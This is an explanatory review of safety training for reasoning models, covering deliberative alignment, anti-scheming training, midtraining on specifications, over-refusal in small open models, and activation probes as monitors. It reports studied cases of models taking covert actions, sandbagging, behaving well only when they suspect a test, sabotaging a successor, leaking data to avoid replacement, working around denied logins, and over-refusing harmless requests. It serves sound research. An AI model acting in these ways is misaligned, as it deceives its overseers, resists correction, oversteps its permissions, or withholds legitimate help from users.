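Guan and colleagues ran ablations, which remove part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that fine-tuning on reasoning that shows how to apply a rule gives the model a strong starting point, and that reinforcement learning then refines how it reasons about safety. In this second stage, the model gets only a score, so it has to find better reasoning itself.

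Developers can vary a model's reasoning time without retraining it. According to Zvi, o1 did somewhat better on safety as the computation for its reasoning increased on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of reasoning is the same step as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each further gain takes more computation than the last.

Reasoning for longer does not always make a model more resistant to attacks. In OpenAI's *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness*, one kind of attack on StrongREJECT succeeded just as often when the model reasoned for longer. In some other tests, attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning time grew, then less often. OpenAI attributes the initial rise to the model needing a minimum amount of reasoning to do what the attacker wants. For example, if an attack tells the model to answer a maths problem with one more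 than the correct result, the model has to solve the problem before it can comply.

The system card allows another rough comparison, between models before and after their safety mitigations. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, these were the shares of safe answers in three categories:

| Category | o1-preview before | o1-preview after | o1 before | o1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation | 57% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
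| Non-violent crime | 87% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Violent crime | 92% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The mitigations made a large difference to o1-preview in the first category. The final o1 could improve very little, because it already gave safe answers at least 96% of the time in all 12 categories. The requests in these categories are OpenAI's easier ones, and the card gives no before-and-after figures for StrongREJECT, where the difference between o1 and GPT-4o was largest.

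### Existing recognition or new rules?

One explanation for the gains is that the model could already recognise most harmful requests, and the training gets it to use that recognition before it answers. The other is that the model learns rules it did not know. Astral Codex Ten favours the first. It argues that a model that does well at college-level maths can surely understand a list of rules, so the hard part is getting the rules to affect its behaviour.

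OpenAI's method of producing the training data supports this view to some extent. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that the model trained on the examples can be the same reasoning model that wrote them, as it was in OpenAI's work. Every fine-tuning example is therefore a response the model could already produce when given the rules, and fine-tuning makes it respond that way without them.

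The results on reasoning time support the same conclusion. Longer reasoning doesn't change the weights, so any gain must come from better use of what the model already has. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI distinguishes a model's knowledge of its specification from its ability to apply it to a particular case, and concludes that more reasoning time helps with the second. But what the model already has includes any rules it learned in fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that it recognised the problem before the safety training.

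The figures from before the mitigations are more direct evidence, at least for o1. It already handled nearly all the standard harmful requests safely, so it must have had some way of identifying them. It might have learned this from its general training text or from earlier safety work.

The ablation of the two training stages doesn't show whether learning the rules or learning the habit of consulting them matters more, because fine-tuning teaches both at once. A better test would train one copy of a model on reasoning that quotes the rules, and another on equally careful reasoning that never mentions them. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) comes closer to this test and reports that putting safety rules directly into the training data brought no benefit. Its method instead lets the model look up external guidelines when it needs them. If that result holds more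 widely, the habit of reasoning matters more than memorising the rules.

However, a model has to learn some rules from the specification because it can't infer them from general knowledge. It can work out that helping someone hide from the police may be wrong, but not exactly where OpenAI draws the line between a refusal and a partial answer, or how OpenAI wants a refusal worded. Guan and colleagues say the method lets them set such boundaries in finer detail than before.

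Learned rules are useful only if the model recognises that they apply. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, which also had this training, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One used neutral engineering language, and the other asked more bluntly how to light the charge. o3 quoted the weapons policy in its reasoning about the blunt version and refused. For the neutral version, the published part of its reasoning went straight to the calculations, and o3 gave all the requested details.

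## Does reasoning over safety rules hold up in new situations and in smaller models?

Models that learn to reason over written rules can follow them in situations their training didn't cover. But the improvement looks smaller in realistic conversations than in staged tests, and small open models that learn to do this also refuse harmless requests more often.

### Training on one kind of deception, testing on many

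The broadest test concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for such behavior. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. A covert action does not prove that a model has a secret aim, but a scheming model would probably have to take covert actions.

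The teams wrote a specification that prohibits covert actions and deception, regardless of instructions or justification. The model must also treat doubtful cases as violations, report any violation, and refuse and alert a person if it cannot comply. They used deliberative alignment to train versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on this specification.

The training scenarios all gave the model an incentive to break a rule in secret. The 26 tests also covered other failures, such as sabotaging useful work or deliberately scoring badly on a test of ability (sandbagging). Separate researchers built the test settings, which ranged from software engineering to company offices and strategic games. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both.

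In the remaining failures, according to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the models sometimes took a covert action without considering the specification, and sometimes considered it but took the action anyway. In a few very rare cases, they badly misrepresented the real principles or made up new ones, much as o1-preview had made up policies.

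OpenAI also tried conversations much closer to real ChatGPT use than the staged tests are. In these, a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it has not. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55%. The improvement was smaller than for covert actions, and OpenAI does not fully understand why. It measured the two differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The conversations also include prompts that might tempt a model to deceive, so 14.2% is not an estimate for everyday use.

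### Better behavior or better recognition of tests?

One possible reason is that a model can recognise a staged test and behave well because it is being tested. In one of the tests, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, after reading that it would not be deployed if anyone discovered the sandbagging. It sometimes graded honestly only because it correctly inferred that the situation was a test of its alignment. In rare cases, it accepted the developers' claim that they could not check its reasoning and deliberately gave a false grade.

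After the anti-scheming training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Apollo Research measured an increase from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such statements from o3's reasoning, and less common when they inserted them. Some of o3's good behavior therefore depends on the model believing that it is being tested.

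As a rough estimate, if every additional reasoning trace that mentioned a test would otherwise have led to a covert action, stated awareness of being tested would explain 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions for o3, and 4.6 points of the 8.4-point fall for o4-mini. Awareness could have contributed more, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Models are likely to notice tests more often in the future. During an experimental OpenAI capabilities training run with no safety training, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A low rate of covert actions in staged tests is weaker evidence about a model that often notices the tests.

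### Hidden goals and further training

The teams also tested whether the training works on a model that already has a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which they called GPT-5 for realism. This also made the model more likely to take other covert actions. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the sabotage, but the teams could still provoke it when they searched for weaknesses. They had not trained the model to resist correction, so a model that understood its training and played along might be harder to fix.

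Developers often continue to train a model after its safety training, which can undo some of the effect. When the teams gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model had also begun to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules. Apollo Research concludes that the method, as tested, is not sufficient for future models. Both o3 and o4-mini are now several generations old.

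### Judging harm before solving the task

Researchers outside the large companies have tried similar training on small open models. Many of these experiments use distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These distilled models reason at length but comply with most harmful requests.

Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *R1-ACT* that these models can nevertheless tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Using 50 of each, they first asked the model directly whether a request was harmful. In another test, they started the model's reasoning with an unfinished sentence and compared the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. The distilled models did about as well as ordinary chat models, which refuse far more often.

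The team then added an instruction to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. In the 8-billion-parameter model, compliance with harmful requests fell from 82.7% to 51.0%. The instruction contains no safety rules, so the model must have used knowledge it already had. Its average score on maths and coding barely changed, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about four points, mainly because it solved five fewer problems in a 30-question maths contest.

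R1-ACT builds the instruction into the model through training. Its 1,000 examples train the model to restate the request, assess whether it is harmful, and then work on a solution. In the 900 examples with harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence assessment and the reasoning ended there. The other 100 had harmless requests and full answers. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on one graphics card.

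The team also trained versions with parts of the method missing. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 99.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusals with no reasoning | 2.1% | 65.2% | 54.1% |
| Harm assessment added | 7.8% | 25.2% | 58.7% |
| Harm assessment and 100 harmless examples | 9.8% | 88.0% | 59.8% |

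Training on bare refusals reduced harmful answers the most, so the safety gain did not come from the assessment step. That step preserved the model's ability in maths and coding, while the harmless examples restored most of its willingness to help. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the harmless examples also raised compliance with harmful requests from 4.1% to 17.1%.

Surface wording could still mislead the trained 7-billion-parameter model. It judged a question about making and storing chlorine gas to be harmless because the user mentioned educational purposes. It also refused a harmless request to explain how to kill a Python process.

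### A thousand examples that cite the rules

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) followed deliberative alignment more closely in *STAR-1*. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests, sorted them into eight categories and wrote a policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 received the relevant policy with each request, reasoned over it and then answered. GPT-4o scored the responses on safety, on whether they applied only relevant rules, and on the quality of the reasoning. Of these examples, 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the team cut them to 1,000 while keeping a mix of topics and sources.

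They fine-tuned five distilled models on these examples without the policies in the prompt. For the three smallest, they also tried the same examples with the reasoning removed:

| Model size | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Safe answers after, reasoning removed | Average reasoning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% | 44.2%, 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% | 60.4%, 57.4% |
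| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 56.3%, 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | not tested | 70.2%, 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | not tested | 74.8%, 76.1% |

Including reasoning in the training examples mattered most for the smallest model and much less for the 8-billion-parameter model, although that model also belongs to a different family. It made results worse in chat models that normally answer without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 97.7% of the time after training on the answers alone and 91.4% when the examples included reasoning. The method therefore seems to suit models that already reason.

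The R1-ACT paper (In et al.) compares its method with STAR-1. With STAR-1, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 17.5% of harmful requests and 78.0% of harmless ones, both worse than with R1-ACT. The paper concludes that a model's own safety knowledge is enough once training activates it, and that external policies can make the model too cautious. The comparison can't establish this, because R1-ACT's training examples included 100 harmless requests and STAR-1's included none. At 14 billion parameters, the model answered slightly more harmless requests with STAR-1 than with R1-ACT.

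### The cost in refused requests

An independent test of STAR-1 found a similar rise in over-refusal on newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Safe answers to harmful requests rose from 65.7% to 90.2%, while average over-refusal on five sets of harmless but sensitive requests rose from 6.0% to 22.0%. On the hardest set, refusals rose from about a fifth of the requests to nearly two thirds. Over-refusal also roughly tripled in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

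More training data reduces this problem but does not remove it. When Wang, Tu and colleagues added harmless requests that resembled harmful ones to the training data, the share of harmless test requests that two models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1% on average. The share of harmful requests they answered safely fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to decide when to use a tool that looks up 107 safety rules. Qwen3-4B then gave safe answers 98.9% of the time, with over-refusal back at 6.0%. The comparison favors their method, because they took harmless training requests from the same collection as the hardest test set. Without that set, the model still over-refused less with the look-up tool than with STAR-1 (6.0% against 11.7% on average), but more than before training (2.6%). A classifier from the same family also supplied the training rewards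 and graded the answers, which could hide some errors.

### Safe answers that one sample misses

A trained model may be able to answer safely but fail to do so consistently. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang trained student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning from separate teacher models. They generated eight answers to each harmful prompt. In a large share of the cases where a single answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

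Suppose a model answers a particular harmful prompt safely 60% of the time. A single answer will be unsafe 40% of the time, but eight sampled answers will all be unsafe less than once in a thousand attempts (0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007). Best-of-n sampling could therefore prevent almost all harmful answers to that prompt if the system could reliably pick a safe one.

Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence based on its word probabilities, raised the attack success rate by between 46% and 87% on three benchmarks. Pathmanathan and Huang had more success comparing activations. They ran each answer through both the trained model and the original student, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, which suggests that they came from tendencies the training had not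 changed.

Generating eight answers instead of one and keeping the answer with the lowest similarity reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average. After the students had also gone through reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22% to 48%. A perfect choice among the eight answers could reduce attack success far more. Before reinforcement learning, the method also lowered the students' accuracy by about 8% on maths problems and 11% on MMLU. An answer that is very unlike the original model's may be a refusal, and the maths and MMLU tests would not show whether the method rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous.

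A 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Larger teachers avoided much of this loss, but they did not always produce safer students. Small students gained less protection against an attacker who revised the request after each failure. The attacker's success rate fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

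### How reasoning can settle the answer early

If a model gives safe and unsafe answers to the same request, the difference may come from its reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and four open models. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

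Scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain of thought than among all the answers to a prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the standard deviation among answers with the same chain of thought averaged only 0.003. The reasoning therefore affected the outcome, because if the model had decided before reasoning, its scores would not have depended on which chain it wrote.

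To find where the decision formed, the team chose 32 prompts for which the reasoning made a large difference. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning and had the model rewrite the rest, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the result.

One prompt asked for help in teaching someone to commit identity theft. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The model may be taking on the request as its own task in the first case and attributing it to someone else in the second, but this doesn't fully explain the scores, because another first-person opening scored only 0.18. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a distilled Qwen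 model, possibly because both models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. Their comparison cannot confirm this because the models also differ in size and other training. A decision can also change late in the reasoning, as in the refusal cliff Yin and colleagues found in other poorly aligned models.

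### Unsafe answers after safe reasoning

A model's reasoning and its answer can also disagree. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 15 models, using about 41,000 prompts per model from public sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two language models acted as judges, rating the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). The team counted the reasoning or the answer as unsafe if the judges' average rating for it reached 4 on any principle.

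A "leak" is unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. When a user asked how to poison someone's food, for example, the model's reasoning covered doses and ways to avoid detection before the model refused. Leaks matter if anyone can read the reasoning. An "escape" is reasoning that looks safe followed by an unsafe answer. When asked for recipes that might exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*, the same model reasoned about the game's setting and then gave instructions for real weapons, a danger that someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed.

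| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

These models include the highest and lowest rates of both escapes and leaks. GPT-OSS-20B had about 12 escapes in 41,000 prompts (0.03%), compared with nearly 700 for the smallest DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-20B's low rates are what one would hope for after deliberative alignment, but the full DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well. Escapes were more common than leaks in six of the 15 models, including both Claude models tested.

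Li, Hou and colleagues propose a form of steering as a remedy. Each principle k has its own direction v_k, a unit vector from the average activation for prompts that led to unsafe outputs to the average for those that led to safe ones. The method changes the activation h to

h′ = h + α Σ v_k

where the sum includes only principles for which h is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one by more than a set margin.

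Suppose the safe average for one principle is (1, 1), the unsafe average is (4, 5), and a prompt has the activation (3, 4). The activation is closer to the unsafe average (a distance of about 1.4) than to the safe one (about 3.6), so the method steers it in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). With the team's preferred strength of α = 2, the activation becomes (1.8, 2.4). The method makes this change once, in the last layer, as the model finishes reading the prompt. Steering every prompt along all 20 directions worked much less well.

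On about 2,000 new prompts, steering reduced the number of unsafe answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 360 to 203, and the number of unsafe reasoning traces from 354 to 197. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three ability tests, which do not measure over-refusal, while the other two models lost more accuracy.

Steering can also make a model's reasoning a less reliable warning of unsafe answers. In MiMo-7B, steering reduced unsafe reasoning traces from 237 to 54, but unsafe answers only from 212 to 161, so at least 107 of the remaining unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges considered safe.

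### Teaching the reasons before the behavior

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model in advance which principles its fine-tuning examples are meant to illustrate. They added a stage between general training on text and fine-tuning, in which the model reads varied synthetic documents about its specification and the reasons behind it. The model is then fine-tuned on examples of good behavior as usual.

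A small experiment trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about different specifications, then fine-tuned both identically on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability specification preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

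For a safety test, the team wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They fine-tuned the models on simple conversations in which the user sends one message. They then tested them as email agents that discover that their company may replace them and have a chance to prevent it by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. This is agentic misalignment. The rates of harmful action were:

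| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. The documents also reduced the need for reasoning in the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on answers alone with the documents did better than fine-tuning with reasoning but without the documents. This could help developers who prefer not to train directly on a model's reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

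The baseline copied only the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment and left out reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that midtraining beats the full method. Midtraining's advantage also shrank as the fine-tuning set grew to as many as 80,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The specification also directly addressed the motive that the test provokes, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers that a specification does not anticipate.

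Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested whether a specification should explain its rules. They compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained each rule and one that divided each rule into many smaller ones. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Explanations might therefore also help with the rare cases in which o3 and o4-mini misrepresented their specification.

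### Trying it on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the approach to a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document describing traits they wanted the model to have. They used it to generate documents about a Gemini with those traits, for midtraining, and chat training examples that demonstrated the traits without mentioning the original document.

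The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, mostly requests for difficult advice, but the four tests were quite different. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, posing as a client with delusions, tried to get Gemini to confirm the delusions. In another, an auditing model had five turns to provoke a violation of a given trait and changed its tactics as it went. The other two gave Gemini tools and put it under pressure to break constraints or protect itself. Fine-tuning improved the results on all four tests, though only mildly on some. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning.

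The team spent weeks on midtraining before getting a positive result, and the models often became much less capable. Starting from a model that had not yet learned to chat and mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data both seemed to help. The final models showed no significant loss of capability. Training examples that each looked reasonable could together teach a bad habit. After training on many conversations in which Gemini sensibly asked for clarification, the model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Over-refusal may arise in the same way when almost every training example ends in a refusal.

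The early midtrained models also had a knowing-doing gap. When asked to list important principles for a language model, they named more of the traits in the document than before, but they did not reliably show those traits in conversation. Getting them to do so took further work on the training data.

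## Which of these methods do deployed assistants use, and with what results?

OpenAI and Anthropic train their assistants on written principles, and Google uses activation probes to detect misuse of Gemini. The strongest evidence from real use is OpenAI's estimate that a 2025 update to ChatGPT cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. But developers usually change several things at once, so their results rarely show how much any one method contributed.

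### Written rules after o1

OpenAI kept using deliberative alignment after o1. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) names it as the training method for o3 and GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still lists it among techniques that help models behave as intended in new situations, but says it is not a complete solution.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI usually keeps it up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, so the models are expected to fall short of it in some ways. Training can also accidentally teach habits that conflict with the spec, and it can't cover every situation that comes up in use.

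OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a much newer model than o1, states that reasoning allows the model to follow OpenAI's policies and that the model learns the Spec by working through many examples of how its principles apply. This description is consistent with deliberative alignment but too general to show whether the training steps are the same as for o1.

### How closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec

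*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, the developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model should write one haiku, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's.

GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times, from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. The median counts, and only a 6 or 7 is compliant. An answer with grades of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 has a median of 6, so it passes. The results were:

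| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The reasoning model led the fast one by 7 points in the first GPT-5 generation and by 3 points in the later pair. The drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 prompts, too few to show that the newer model is worse. GPT-5 Thinking may also have benefited from grading its own answers. The oldest models were at a disadvantage because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them.

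The prompts behind these scores are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and a missed formatting instruction counts as much as a dangerous answer, so the scores are not safety rates. They are also based on an older version of the Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized around five values in October 2026.

### Results for current models

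The GPT-6 Astra card reports harder tests, in which the model works as an agent. In one set, it used workplace software such as email and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy in the prompt that states when the model must ask the user for approval. The table gives the share of runs with a harmful or unauthorized outcome:

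| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The written policy more than halved the older model's rate but made little difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with such actions.

Another test measured how models respond to a barrier, such as a denied login. GPT-5.6 Sol saw the barrier and looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. This is a knowing-doing gap in a released model, although most of the situations were low-stakes and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards.

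OpenAI also simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. But the judge looked for misbehavior in the chain of thought, and the card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there, so some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning. This is less of a concern for the workplace results, which count outcomes. None of these tests isolates the effect of reasoning over the Spec, since OpenAI changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading. They also don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes.

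Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic uses the constitution's principles to train Claude to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, while OpenAI publishes more detailed guidelines.

Anthropic uses an AI investigator to measure adherence to its constitution. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary, the investigator studies 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. It builds scenarios that force a choice between the two, and each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3. *Claude's Constitution*, from the same site, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored low on the constitution's hard limits relative to other areas.

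Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 says the model adheres particularly well to the constitution. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved on its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Such mentions weaken the evidence from its test results, as they did for o3. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

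### Sending sensitive messages to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast and reasoning models. If the system detected signs of acute distress, it would now use a model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because models trained with deliberative alignment apply safety guidelines more consistently.

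Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch happens one message at a time and that users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT. A false alarm does less harm here than with a filter that refuses, because the user still gets an answer. Some users still objected, and Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users.

Here, the detected signal changes which model answers. The original model is unchanged, so the gap between its latent recognition and its behavior remains.

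OpenAI soon changed which model receives sensitive conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates an update of ChatGPT's default model to October 3, and TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations* quotes OpenAI as saying that it sends sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model. Gizmodo reported that by the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive queries to reasoning models, partly because it considered the new fast model better at handling them. The change was part of a move that also saved money.

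OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for the October update. The compliance figures come from automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on each subject, and the last column gives OpenAI's estimates for real traffic:

| Subject | Compliant before | Compliant after | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
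| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

The test results measure the retrained default model, so they are not evidence that routing works. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall seen in real traffic to both the new model and "additional safeguards", which may include routing.

Improvements on the tests did not always carry over fully to real traffic. In the first row, undesired responses fell by 89% on the tests (from 73% to 8%) but by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

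OpenAI trained the model using detailed written guides to good and bad responses. The results support training on written guidance, but they provide little evidence about whether reasoning over that guidance helps, because the default model was a chat model rather than a reasoning model.

Anthropic has also used a form of routing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in place of Claude Fable 5. Developers who sent flagged prompts to Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback.

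### Giving the warning to the model that answers

A system can also pass the signal to the model and let the model adjust its answer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this for cases where a request looks ordinary but an earlier conversation contained signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, about the earlier signs. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when the note is relevant to a serious safety concern.

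With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 52%, if it is a relative gain, could mean a rise from 50% to 76% or from 10% to about 15%. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that could affect the answer.

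OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk.

These signals change the answer itself, so they are ChatGPT's closest equivalent to the methods tested on open models. But they come from outside the model rather than from its own activations.

### Probes as monitors

Google and Anthropic have applied probes to the activations of their own assistants. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model would need to check the prompt.

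Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A new design that uses the highest token score instead of the average improved accuracy on long prompts without the compute needed to train on them. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

The combined system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it consulted Flash on about 8% of prompts, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The team also reports that a combined system can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

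Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. However, they measured accuracy on test sets, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads the activations while Claude writes. This complicates training because each label covers a whole conversation, and even a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly.

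The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave high scores more influence on the training loss. A position with score z gets a weight proportional to e^z, so three positions scoring 3, 0 and −3 get about 95%, 5% and 0.2% of the weight. The probe can thus rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot to the loss.

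When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation. The final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so a low classifier score can outweigh a suspiciously high probe score. On a collection of past attacks, a probe and a classifier together worked better than two classifiers, because they shared fewer mistakes than the two classifiers did.

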